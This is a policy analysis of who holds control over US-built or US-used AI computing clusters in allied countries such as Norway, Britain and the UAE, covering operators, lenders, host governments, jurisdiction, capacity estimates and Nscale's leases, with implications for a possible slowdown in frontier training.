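# Who controls US-built AI clusters in the Gulf, Europe and other allied countries

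## What it means to control a computing cluster in another country

US companies build or rent large AI clusters, or supply the chips for them, in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, the United Kingdom and other countries friendly to the United States. A cluster is a large number of AI chips in one place, networked so that they can work on a single training run, the long computation that produces a new AI model. The leading US developers, or labs, use clusters to train new models and to run finished ones for customers (inference).

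If those labs delayed or limited the training of more capable models, whether by choice, by agreement or because a law required it, training on their clusters abroad might slow down too. The clusters might also stand idle or be used by someone else. The outcome depends on who can decide what a given cluster does, and abroad that decision can involve several companies and at least two governments.

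A lab in San Francisco can train a model on chips in northern Norway without sending anyone there. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) catalogues systems that stand on one contiguous campus, can support large-scale training and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance at the time. About three quarters of the computing performance in the dataset was in the United States, though the paper estimates that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world total. The paper warns that a system's location does not determine who uses it, because customers can use many of these systems remotely.

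### The parties

In the simplest arrangement, one company does everything. The big cloud companies, known as hyperscalers, run vast sites mainly for their own workloads. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *Financing the Data Center Boom* contrasts them with colocation companies, which lease space to others. In leased space, the roles are split between different companies.

The building owner has the land, the power connection and the cooling. The chip owner holds title to the chips and may be a different company. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes deals in which a special finance vehicle buys chips from Nvidia, the main supplier, and leases them to the company that wants to use them. The operator runs the cluster day to day and holds administrative access, meaning the accounts and keys that let someone start a machine, create a user or lock one out. The tenant, called the "offtaker" in contracts,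 rents the computing power. A neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, is often both chip owner and operator.

At its 230-megawatt campus in Narvik, northern Norway, the British neocloud Nscale runs the machines and Microsoft is a customer. Nscale (2026) announced in April that it would add more than 30,000 Nvidia chips there to supply Microsoft, and that it alone would manage the project.

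Lenders that finance the chips may also gain some control over a cluster. In February Nscale (2026) announced a $1.4 billion loan, backed by its chips, from lenders led by funds that PIMCO, Blue Owl and LuminArx manage. According to Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Nscale, the money will finance clusters in Norway, Portugal, Iceland and the UK. Lenders do not log in to the clusters, but Clifford Chance's *GPU infrastructure* (2026), a briefing on how such deals work, lists "step-in" rights and the right to replace a failing party among the contract clauses that still matter. After a default, a lender with those rights could have a large say in who operates the cluster. The same briefing describes sites with several borrowers and chip manufacturers that guarantee part of the rent, so many companies can have a stake in one building.

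The governments involved are the host government, meaning the government of the country where the cluster is located, and the US government. The US government has authority over US companies and regulates exports of advanced chips.

### Five powers

Control of a computing cluster includes at least five separate powers: to stop the cluster, to choose what it runs, to admit or exclude users, to withhold new chips and support, and to take physical possession of it.

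Several parties can stop a cluster. The operator can shut the machines down, the landlord can cut the power, and the host government can order either of them to do it. An enemy can attack the site. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) reports that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East on 1 March 2026, and that losing cooling, transformers or generators can be enough to take a large cluster offline. A tenant can take the milder step of stopping its own jobs, which leaves the chips on but idle.

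Choosing what a cluster computes requires software, data and skilled staff. Continuing with an existing model also requires its weights, the stored numbers that make up a trained model. Normally the tenant has this power because it submits the jobs, though the operator can see part of what goes on. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argued that companies providing computing power could act as record keepers, verifiers and enforcers for regulators. They judged that billing information and basic technical data on hardware use would probably let a provider tell a training run from inference and estimate how much computing it used. Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider could not check which data the customer trained on or whether the customer ran a particular safety test. A slowdown that limits training but not inference would require someone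 to be able to tell the two apart.

The operator normally admits and excludes users, as far as the contract allows. Heim and colleagues mostly use "enforcement" to mean exercising this power by restricting a customer's access or refusing a type of work. The same power lets the operator decide whether chips that one lab has stopped using go to another.

The chipmaker, other suppliers and, through export controls, the US government can withhold new chips and support. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) cites export controls and sanctions as proof that decisions made elsewhere can restrict a region's access to computing. The power has a wide reach. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) found US-designed chips in every AI project outside the United States for which it had information on the chips. But the power works slowly, because the chips already installed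 keep running when new ones are withheld.

Whoever can post guards at a computing cluster ultimately has physical control of it, and that is usually the host government. The government can also act without force. The law firm Quinn Emanuel warns investors that a host state can change its energy, tax or national-security rules once the money is spent and the owner can no longer move the asset. However, a government that takes possession of the racks does not automatically get the administrator's passwords or the tenant's staff.

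Halting a cluster is easier than keeping it halted, which matters directly for a slowdown. Almost any of the parties can halt it, but it stays halted only if everyone else who could restart it or let in a new user refrains from doing so.

### Territory, nationality and actual control

States claim legal authority over a cluster on two main grounds. The territorial principle gives a state jurisdiction over conduct on its soil or with substantial effects there. It is the usual basis for regulating a data centre, and it favours the host government. The nationality principle gives a state jurisdiction over its own nationals, including companies, even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues describe the company that operates a data centre as a "jurisdictional hook", a legal basis on which its home government can claim authority over activity in another country. The United States and China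 already apply this idea to data, with laws that require their companies to hand it over on request, wherever they store it.

A government can also use taxes to influence what its own country's companies do abroad. Mollman (2026), in *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*, reported that on 20 November President Trump threatened a "tremendous tax" on US companies that build data centers overseas and said his administration would block a proposed site in Finland. Trump did not explain how the tax would work or which companies would pay it, and admitted that his own officials had not yet heard of it. The tax is only a threat for now, and a tax on US companies that build abroad might miss a US company that only rents from a foreign neocloud.

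Richardson and colleagues state that a government with jurisdiction over a data centre does not necessarily control it, and that the outcome depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and international agreements. International law generally bars a state from using its powers on another state's territory without consent, so US officials cannot send marshals to shut down a cluster in Narvik, Norway. They can fine a company in Seattle or prosecute its managers, and those penalties may well persuade the company to shut the cluster down. The Norwegian government can send police to the site, but they may be locked out of the system if the people with administrative access are in another country.

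The two claims can also conflict. If Washington told a US operator to stop and the host government told it to carry on, the company would have to break one country's law or the other's. Richardson and colleagues expect governments would have to negotiate such conflicts through diplomatic channels, as they did after the CLOUD Act, the 2018 US law on access to data that US companies hold abroad. That may be realistic for data requests, which can wait, but a dispute over a training run already under way would leave much less time.

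Writers disagree about how much a country gains by hosting AI clusters. A report from the Carnegie Endowment argues that the countries that host the buildout will shape who controls AI and how people use it. NYU DRI's *The AI Race Beyond Chips* argues nearly the opposite, that hosting hardware is not the same as governing it and that the financing and operating agreements settle who has access, who sets prices and whose standards apply. The two views conflict less when each power is considered separately. Contracts settle who chooses the work and who gets an account, as long as everyone honours them. But because the cluster is on its territory, the host government can stop or seize it whatever the contracts provide. Brookings adds that the risk to the United States depends on whether a US hyperscaler or a foreign company operates the site, and the example below supports this.

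### An invented example

In a hypothetical country allied with the United States, a local property firm owns a building with a large power connection. A British neocloud has filled the building with 50,000 Nvidia chips, which it bought with a loan secured by the chips, and it operates the cluster. A US lab rents exclusive use of the whole cluster for five years.

| Power | Who holds it in ordinary times | Who could override or take it |
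|---|---|---|
| Stop the cluster | The neocloud; the landlord, by cutting power | The host government, by order |
| Choose its work | The US lab | The neocloud, by ending the lab's access |
| Admit or exclude users | The neocloud, within the contract | The host government, by order; the lender after a default, by replacing the neocloud |
| Withhold new chips and support | Nvidia and other suppliers | The US government, through export controls |
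| Take physical possession | The neocloud, which has title, in the landlord's building | The host government, by law or force; the lender, through local courts |

If the lab decides to pause training, it stops its jobs and either leaves the chips idle or switches them to inference. As long as the lab keeps paying the full rent, the neocloud has no right to sell the capacity to anyone else. Lenders want this kind of contract. Clifford Chance lists "take-or-pay" terms, under which the tenant pays whether or not it uses the capacity, among the points that decide whether a deal can get financing.

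In this arrangement, the pause lasts about as long as somebody is willing to pay for idle chips. If the lab stops paying, the neocloud still has a loan to repay on those chips. Pinsent Masons reports that lenders set terms of only three to five years on such loans because the chips lose value. The neocloud will look for a new tenant, under pressure from its lender, and that tenant could be the host government or a lab that has not slowed down.

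If jurisdiction rests on nationality alone, a US government order binds the lab but not the British neocloud or the local landlord, so it achieves no more than the lab's own decision did. To stop either of them from re-letting the capacity, the US government would have to rely on export controls over the chips, or on help from the British or host government.

The host government could order the neocloud to give a domestic user access, and seize the site if the neocloud refused. After seizing it, the government would have the building and 50,000 chips, but it might not have administrative access or support from Nvidia. It would have the lab's model weights only if the lab had left a copy there that the government could read.

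If the operator were instead a US hyperscaler, with the same building owner and location, a single order from Washington could reach the company that can stop the machines and shut out users. The operator's nationality is therefore a better predictor of what happens in a slowdown than the building owner's.

Contracts can make these distinctions less clear. The newsletter article *Neoclouds* describes a site in Ward County, Texas, where a former bitcoin miner called Ionic Digital owns the property, Nscale leases it and Microsoft is the customer. Nvidia has guaranteed the first five years of Nscale's rent, up to $860.3 million. If Nscale becomes insolvent, Microsoft may take over the lease within 30 days. Because the site is in Texas, there is no separate host government that could come into conflict with the US government. In another country, a similar clause could let a US company take over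 a foreign operator's lease, though that would not by itself transfer ownership of the chips.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Counts of sites, such as Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects outside the United States, give a rough idea of how much capacity US companies operate abroad, and so how much a claim based on a company's nationality might cover. For a particular cluster, ownership and lease records are better, since they can identify the landlord, the operator and the tenant. These records go out of date easily. A partner at Clifford Chance describes US developers who want the assets to stay in place while their ownership and financing change. US export law shows which duties still apply to a chip after delivery and whether a new user needs US government permission. The US-UAE agreement shows what the two governments have promised each other about one large group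 of clusters. Law on the reach of US orders can identify the companies that a mandatory slowdown would bind. Past takeovers show what host governments have done when they wanted a foreign-owned asset badly enough. Technical evidence can help estimate how long a cluster would keep doing useful work after its operator and suppliers withdrew.

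## Counts of AI data centres abroad run by US companies

Richardson and colleagues' study of 775 projects is the broadest public count of data centres outside the United States. It came out in August 2025, but its data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before OpenAI announced the foreign sites in its Stargate building programme.

To build the list, the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any sovereign compute projects, such as data centres, supercomputers or partnerships with large companies. They traced the answers to news stories, government announcements and industry reports, and checked every entry by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, worth about $360 billion, some built and some only planned. The word "sovereign" probably biases the sample towards projects that governments present as national capacity, so an ordinary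 Amazon or Google cloud site may not turn up.

A company counted as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it. Well-known cloud companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, counted by default, and a researcher then checked each case. A company that only supplied money or hardware did not count, so using Nvidia chips was not enough to make a project US-operated. This definition of "operator" is looser than one that requires administrative access. For example, the default list includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space in its buildings.

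A simple count gives a ministry's server room the same weight as a billion-dollar campus. Weighting by chip count would solve this, but most projects had not published one, so Richardson and colleagues weighted projects by reported investment. They assumed that computing power rises in proportion to spending, and acknowledge that bulk discounts and local building costs distort the comparison. Spending on a general cloud site may also go largely to storage and conventional processors, so it is worth looking separately at projects with reported AI uses.

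| Operator's nationality | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Host country (other than China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

US companies ran relatively few projects, but those projects were large. They also owned, funded or supplied hardware to many projects that they did not run. Including these, US companies had a role in projects with 93% of AI value, compared with 56% for the projects they operated. For the other 37%, any influence Washington has comes through supply or finance rather than through the operator.

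The main weakness is the last row, which covers projects with unidentified operators. If none of those operators were American, the US share of total value would stay at 48%, and if all of them were, it would be 84%. For AI projects the range is 56% to 81%. Leaving out the unidentified projects gives about 75% of total value, which Richardson and colleagues take as a sign that 48% may be too low. That inference holds only if the unidentified operators resemble the known ones. Some of these projects may be planned sites that had not yet named an operator, and could end up with either a US or a non-US one. The researchers also found more than $10 billion of projects in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa with no identifiable US or Chinese operator.

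Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing power the US government could claim jurisdiction over. They took an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and added the US-operated share of the rest, which gives 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48 = 0.76. Using the AI share of 56% instead gives 80%. However, Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centres in general. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States has about three quarters of AI computing specifically, which gives 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.56 = 0.89. In all three calculations, most of the computing power counted is in the United States.

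### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Richardson and colleagues' analysis has no category for tenants, so a site that a foreign company runs entirely for Microsoft looks the same as one with no US customer. Newer data from the research group Epoch AI partly address this by listing chip owners and users separately.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts chips that a lab rents as the cloud company's. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Richardson and colleagues also find that a handful of US cloud companies dominate, but Epoch's figure supports this only loosely, because it includes all computing power inside the United States and the ownership data do not record where chips are. A companion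 dataset on chip use, which covers five leading developers according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), does not record location either.

Epoch's database of individual sites, which covered 99 data centres at the end of November, is the best source on location. Epoch finds sites through news, company statements and satellite images, then estimates their power and computing capacity. It measures capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The database is a poor guide to totals. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) estimated that it covered 26% of the world's AI computing capacity in March, with 5.2 million H100-equivalents in operation at the listed sites out of 20.2 million sold. But Epoch looks for the largest sites first, so the database is much better for checking whether any foreign site is big enough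 for frontier training.

The three working sites abroad that Epoch assigns to US chip owners are small, with about 259,000 H100-equivalents in total. Google has about 124,000 at Waltham Cross, just north of London, according to a September copy of the data from Globaia (2026). Epoch AI's *Oracle Batam* lists 84,000 at an Indonesian site, and Oracle probably owns them. The US neocloud CoreWeave owns 51,000 in southern Norway, and Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway* lists OpenAI as the user but marks this as speculative.

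At most of the larger sites under construction, by contrast, a foreign company owns the chips and a US company uses them. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway* lists Nscale as the likely owner and Microsoft as the likely user, and Epoch AI lists the same two companies for Sines in Portugal. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* lists OpenAI as the user of the Abu Dhabi site and the Emirati company G42 as the likely chip owner. If Epoch AI's forecasts are right, these three sites will have about 2.76 million H100-equivalents by early 2028, more than ten times the current total at the three US-owned sites.

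Richardson and colleagues would not have counted Nscale or G42 as US operators. Foreign operators from neither the US nor China accounted for 12% of the projects in their study and almost none of the value in 2024. A repeat of the study in 2028 could therefore show a smaller US-operated share even if US labs were using far more capacity abroad. The result would depend on whether the chip owners also run the machines. This is uncertain at Stargate UAE because, as Epoch notes, G42, Oracle or both may be acquiring the chips.

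### Comparing the sites by power

Developers usually give a site's size in megawatts (MW), but the figure can measure different things. Epoch ranks sites by IT power, the capacity available to the computing hardware. Total facility power also includes cooling and other overheads and is typically 20–50% higher. Both are measures of capacity, and average consumption is lower than either.

The largest US site to set beside Narvik and Stargate UAE is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gave it about 946 MW of IT power in both September and early November. On those figures:

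- Narvik's planned 230 MW is 24% of Colossus 2 (230 ÷ 946).
- Stargate UAE's first 200 MW is 21% (200 ÷ 946).

By the end of November Epoch had raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which lowers the shares to 18% and 16%.

Narvik's share may be even lower, because the 230 MW could well be total facility power. For companies other than hyperscalers, Epoch normally assumes that total facility power is 1.4 times IT power. That would leave 164 MW for computing, or 13% of the new Colossus 2 figure. Epoch forecasts 92 MW in the first two buildings at the end of 2026, or 7% of that figure. In July it judged from satellite images that no building was yet in operation.

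Power is only a rough guide to computing capacity, since newer chips do more work per megawatt. Epoch expects Narvik's 92 MW to support 265,000 H100-equivalents, or 18% of the 1,475,000 at Colossus 2. That forecast looks high for this year. It works out to about 2,900 H100-equivalents per megawatt, against about 1,200 at Colossus 2, so Epoch seems to have assumed a newer generation of chips. But Converge Digest's *Nscale Expands Microsoft Deal with 30,000 NVIDIA Rubin GPUs* reports that Narvik's Rubin chips, from Nvidia's next generation, are due in 2027. Globaia's copy of the data also lists a Melbourne site with Nvidia GB300 chips, where 41 MW supports about 46,000 H100-equivalents. At that ratio, Narvik's 92 MW would support about 105,000 H100-equivalents. ITPro's *OpenAI is teaming up with Nscale and Aker* reported in 2025 that the original plan was for 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end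 of 2026.

All these estimates are approximate. Epoch says about 80% of its IT power figures should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Estimates of computing capacity can change more, because they also depend on which chips a site contains. Between June and September, Epoch cut its estimate for an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, China, from about 130,000 H100-equivalents to 32,000.

### Converting Microsoft's chips in the UAE

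Public figures for Microsoft's own chips in the UAE use a different unit, the equivalent of Nvidia's older A100. Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE* (2025) reported that Microsoft had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s there under licences from the Biden administration. The Trump administration then allowed it to ship the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, including Nvidia's newer GB300s.

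The conversion to H100-equivalents takes three steps:

1. Add the two amounts: 21,500 + 60,400 = 81,900 A100-equivalents.
2. Compare the chips at 8-bit precision, as Epoch does. Nvidia rates the A100 at 624 trillion operations per second and the H100 at 1,979 trillion, so one A100 is worth 624 ÷ 1,979 = 0.315 of an H100.
3. Multiply: 81,900 × 0.315 = about 25,800 H100-equivalents.

Epoch's own data give almost the same ratio. Epoch counts a site in Atlanta with 11,000 H100s and 1,448 A100s as 11,470 H100-equivalents, so the A100s add 470, or about 0.32 each.

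The total is equivalent to about 10,000 GB300s, which is less than 2% of Colossus 2 and about half of CoreWeave's single site in Norway. It counts licensed chips, which may differ from what Microsoft has installed, and leaves out any approvals after November 2025. Even so, these chips could not support a frontier training run and are better suited to serving finished models to customers or training much smaller ones.

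The planned British sites are not much bigger. Converge Digest's *Nscale Confirms UK Expansion with Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI* reports that Nscale's Loughton campus will open in early 2027 with 23,040 GB300s. Each has the computing power of about 2.5 H100s, so the total is around 58,000 H100-equivalents, or 4% of Colossus 2. The companies call it the UK's largest AI supercomputer, but Epoch estimates that Google already has twice as much computing power at Waltham Cross. OpenAI's Stargate UK would start with up to 8,000 chips and might grow to 31,000.

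### Which foreign sites could host a frontier training run

There is no agreed minimum size for a frontier training run. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) describes a 100 MW data centre as large but no longer at frontier scale. Another yardstick is the largest known site at a given date, which in Epoch AI's series had about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025, 470,000 in December 2025 and 690,000 in March 2026. The record has doubled about every seven months. The table compares the foreign sites with Colossus 2 as it stood at the end of November 2026.

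| Site | Likely chip owner | Likely or possible user | H100-equivalents | Compared with Colossus 2 now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | Unknown | Unknown | 584,000, operating | 40% |
| Waltham Cross, UK | Google | Google DeepMind | 124,000, operating | 8% |
| Batam, Indonesia | Oracle | Unknown | 84,000, operating | 6% |
| CoreWeave Norway | CoreWeave | OpenAI | 51,000, operating | 3% |
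| Narvik, Norway | Nscale | Microsoft | 265,000, forecast for end of 2026 | 18% |
| Stargate UAE, first 200 MW | G42 | OpenAI | 253,000, forecast for December 2026 | 17% |
| Sines, Portugal | Nscale | Microsoft | 470,000, forecast for September 2027 | 32% |
| Stargate UAE, full 1,000 MW | G42 | OpenAI | 2,021,000, forecast for January 2028 | 137% |

No site in the table with a known US owner or user is currently big enough to compete with the leading US clusters. Phillips-Robins and colleagues judged in June that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined had less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses.

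The only operating site close in size is DayOne Nusajaya in Johor, Malaysia. At 584,000 H100-equivalents, it would have been the largest in Epoch AI's series as recently as February. But Epoch's *DayOne Nusajaya* lists the chip owner as unknown, so the site cannot be counted as US-run. It is also unclear whether the site is a single cluster, because Epoch groups nearby buildings into one data centre whether or not a network connects them, and several tenants may share the space.

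A smaller site could still train a large model, but more slowly. All else being equal, a run that took three months on all of Colossus 2 would take about 17 months on the first phase of Stargate UAE. A lab racing its competitors would not accept that delay, because the model would be out of date before it was finished. During a long slowdown, the leading models would improve less over those 17 months, so a run of that length might become worthwhile for someone outside the agreement.

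Stargate UAE is the only foreign site in the table that could plausibly host a training run near the frontier by 2028. Its projected 2.02 million H100-equivalents would exceed the capacity of any site operating today, but would be only 55% of the 3.7 million that Epoch forecasts for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana at the same date. Its power capacity would be 44% of the 2,263 MW planned for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin.

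The January 2028 date is doubtful. In late November Epoch still listed the site's current capacity as zero, and its latest satellite image of the site was a year old. That image showed no clear sign of construction beyond the first two buildings, and it predates the war that reached the Gulf's data centres in March.

Chip supply could also hold the project back. Epoch cites reports that G42, Oracle or both may acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. Two years' allowance would be 200,000 chips, which would have to average ten H100-equivalents each, four times the rating of a GB300, to reach 2.02 million, so the full site would probably need a larger allowance. The extra chips could come from the 400,000 a year that, according to Middle East Eye, were envisaged for US-managed projects under the US–UAE agreement.

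Sines would reach 470,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027, the size of the world's largest site in December 2025. That might be enough to reproduce a 2026 model but not to keep up with the industry leaders in 2028. Phillips-Robins and colleagues similarly expect the gigawatt-scale projects planned in France and Australia to match, at best, what the industry leaders built years earlier.

These comparisons assume that the US sites keep growing. A slowdown in training would not by itself stop construction, but an agreement that also capped the size of US clusters would change the ranking. If Colossus 2 stayed at its November 2026 size, a fully built Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi would be more than a third larger.

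## Ownership and lease records for sites in Norway, Britain and other allied countries

Epoch marks the chip owners at Narvik and Sines only as "likely". Company announcements, loan documents and a stock market filing give firmer evidence about Narvik and several other sites. Nscale was the developer, and usually the owner, of those that US companies had advertised as their own projects. The records also show that one tenant can easily replace another.

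### Narvik

OpenAI launched the Narvik project in July 2025 under the name Stargate Norway. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway*, Nscale would design and build the site, and a 50/50 joint venture between Nscale and Aker, a Norwegian industrial investment company, would own it. OpenAI said it "welcomes the opportunity to be an initial offtaker", with an option to rent more later, but that wording did not commit it to renting anything.

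Nscale (2025) said on the same day that it and Aker had committed about $1 billion to a first phase of 20 MW, or 9% of the advertised 230 MW and 100,000-chip project's planned power. Later phases would follow as customers signed contracts. The partners also promised Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access, but neither company said how many chips this would cover or what they would charge.

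In September 2025, before OpenAI signed, Microsoft agreed to rent capacity at the site for five years, in a contract that SiliconANGLE (2025) put at $6.2 billion. Aker was meanwhile moving its interest from the site into Nscale. Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025) reported that Aker would contribute $285 million in cash and land, including the land for the data centre, for 9.3% of Nscale.

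Nscale (2026) raised $2 billion in March in a funding round that Aker co-led. Particle News, a news aggregator, reports that Nscale folded the joint venture into the parent company at about that time. By July an Aker subsidiary held 22.68% of Nscale, according to a lobbying registration filed with the Clerk of the US House of Representatives (2026). When Aker held half the shares in the venture, it could probably have blocked any decision about Narvik. It now has a smaller stake in a British company with sites in several countries. Aker's chief executive sits on Nscale's board, which gives Aker influence, but probably no veto over a single site unless a shareholder agreement provides one.

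Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026) reported on 15 April that OpenAI had discussed the campus but had not concluded an agreement, and that Microsoft would rent another 30,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips there. Nscale said that month that it alone would manage the project, but in July it formed an operating company with the energy group Nordkraft. How much this affects who controls the cluster depends on whether the new company has administrative access to the servers or only runs the power supply and cooling.

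| Role at Narvik | Plan in July 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Site owner | Joint venture, half Nscale and half Aker | Nscale, with Aker as a large shareholder |
| Chip owner | Not announced | Probably Nscale |
| Operator | Not spelled out | Nscale, with Nordkraft in an operating company |
| Main tenant | OpenAI | Microsoft |

The important point for a slowdown is that the capacity OpenAI did not take went to another US company, which had taken over the site eight and a half months after the launch. OpenAI had no contract that would have let it keep the space empty, and Nscale had a strong incentive to fill it.

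The case is weaker evidence about a cluster already in use. In April Nvidia had not yet delivered the machines, so Nscale did not have to interrupt a job or lock anyone out. Both companies were also American. If a slowdown bound every US company that might want the space, Nscale would have to look for a tenant outside the US or leave the chips idle.

Microsoft may not be the final user either. It sells cloud computing to other companies, including OpenAI, so OpenAI's models could still run in Narvik. A lease identifies the company that pays Nscale, but that company may rent the computing to others.

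### Loughton and Stargate UK

Nscale's main British project is the Loughton campus in Essex, where Microsoft was to be the main tenant. Particle News reported a target of opening at 50 MW in late 2026 and growing to 90 MW.

Dina (2026), in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale's UK data centre before IPO*, relayed the Telegraph's report on 18 October that Microsoft had since pulled out as the anchor tenant, the large customer whose rent makes a project viable. The article also mentioned delays in connecting the site to the grid. Wheatley (2026), in *Neocloud operator Nscale's IPO plans could be at risk*, instead described Microsoft as cancelling the project. Nscale is the developer, so it can still finish the site without Microsoft if it finds another tenant and the money.

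If it does, the cluster could have a British owner and operator and no US tenant. US parties would then hold only one of the five powers, the power to withhold new chips and support, and that power is weaker as long as chips for Britain need no US licence. The new tenant could be a British public body. Particle News reports that UK officials already promote Nscale as part of a push for "sovereign AI".

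OpenAI's British project, Stargate UK, was smaller. Nscale was to help OpenAI set it up with up to 8,000 chips at first, but OpenAI paused the plan in April 2026, the same month Microsoft took the additional capacity in Narvik. A pause at this stage does little to reduce the total computing power in use, because a supplier can send uninstalled chips to another customer. The 8,000 chips are less than 2% of the 461,000 covered by Nscale's contracts at the end of August.

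Microsoft then decided not to use an option to expand its lease at a Texas data centre, as Lee (2026) reported in early November in *Nscale's US$35 billion IPO faces fresh uncertainty*. This may be the Ward County site, where Microsoft is already Nscale's customer. An option lets the tenant rent more space without obliging it to, so declining one leaves the existing lease in place. A lab that wanted to slow down would probably start by letting its options lapse, because that should cost it little. The operator could then offer the space to anyone.

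In these cases US companies dropped or reduced their plans early, without any government ordering them to. Leaving a running cluster midway through a five-year lease would be much harder, and no company did that in these cases.

### Glomfjord and its Chinese tenant

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, has been a customer of Nscale's older Norwegian site, at Glomfjord on the Arctic Circle. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) cites a September Financial Times report that nearly three quarters of Nscale's 2025 sales came from Spring, a Singapore subsidiary of ByteDance. Spring rented Nvidia chips in Norway that ByteDance could not buy in China. The Financial Times described the arrangement as legal.

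According to a loan agreement attached to a draft of Nscale's stock market filing, Macquarie Bank acted as agent for a $105 million loan that financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at Glomfjord. The agreement also names Spring's contract with an Nscale company. At about 2.3 H100s per B200, the chips are equivalent to roughly 5,300 H100s, which is less than half a percent of Colossus 2's computing power and too little for ByteDance to train a frontier model.

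Nscale had hoped for a much larger deal. Bloomberg's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described an April 2025 offering document in which Nscale sought about $2.7 billion based on a pending partnership with ByteDance. The data centres would have let companies such as ByteDance train and run models. Nscale sought this partnership with a Chinese developer three months before the launch of Stargate Norway, and before it became known for working with American developers.

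EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reported in October that Nscale was developing the Glomfjord site for ByteDance and was six months behind schedule because of cooling-system leaks, local regulations and construction delays. Spring was already paying for chips in Norway in 2025, so the delayed part is presumably an extension.

Glomfjord matters for a slowdown because it shows that Chinese companies might also rent the chips. Nscale, a neocloud in an allied country, served Microsoft and ByteDance at the same time, and neither its ownership nor its location prevented this. *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg report that Nscale now needs a licence to keep serving ByteDance in Norway and Iceland, under a November 2026 US rule on remote access by Chinese firms.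 If Washington refused the licence, ByteDance would have to leave, but the chips would stay in Glomfjord and their British owner would still have to pay for them.

Faisal also reports that the Macquarie loan required Nscale to monitor how its tenant, Spring, used the chips and to report suspicious configurations. If that is right, a private lender has already imposed a duty much like the one Heim and colleagues proposed that regulators impose. Faisal does not say what counted as suspicious or whether Nscale ever reported anything, but the clause suggests that a lender can obtain monitoring by contract, without a new law in Norway or Britain.

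### Nscale's stock market filing

Nscale (2026) announced on 18 September that it had filed a registration statement, the document a company publishes before it sells shares to the US public. It filed an amended version on 12 November. The filing covers customers, debts and risks in far more detail than a press release, and US law penalises false statements in it.

The evidence suggests that Nscale owns the chips. EconoTimes reports that Nscale earns revenue from its contracts only after it has acquired, installed and put into service the equipment. Its customers pay for computing capacity. Nscale also describes the February loan as "backed by GPUs", and a company can normally pledge only property that it or another company in its group owns. A special finance company within the group may hold the formal title, as in many such deals. In either case, Microsoft appears to have a right to use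 the chips but no ownership of them.

At the end of August, about 25,000 of the 461,000 chips under contract, or 5%, were running. They accounted for $2.6 billion of the $103.4 billion total contract value. By the November filing, active contracts had grown to $6.4 billion out of $105.8 billion, according to *Nscale's IPO filing shows $5.5bn of debt* (Dina, 2026).

Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of Nscale's contract value at the end of August. The Microsoft contracts allow payments of up to about $43.8 billion through December 2033, and the Anthropic contracts up to about $44.6 billion. The Anthropic capacity is at a campus in West Virginia, so more than two fifths of the contract value comes from a site on US soil. A British company may own that cluster, but it has no foreign host government that could block a US order.

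The termination terms in the news reports mostly protect the customer against late delivery. The contracts set delivery milestones and service requirements, with penalties for delay, and Anthropic may end part of its agreement if Nscale misses a stated deadline. A lab that simply wanted to train less could not use this right. If Nscale delivered on time, the lab would have to keep paying, negotiate an exit or break the contract.

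Delays could still let a lab that had decided to slow down lawfully end part of its contract. With about 95% of the chips not yet active in August and Glomfjord half a year late, some deadlines will probably slip. Nscale might already be short of money by then. *Nscale loses $1.02bn in six months* (Rijo, 2026) reports that no lender had yet committed financing for the Anthropic project. So a slowdown in the next year or two might prevent some clusters from being built, whereas in 2029 the clusters would already be finished and their owners would need new tenants.

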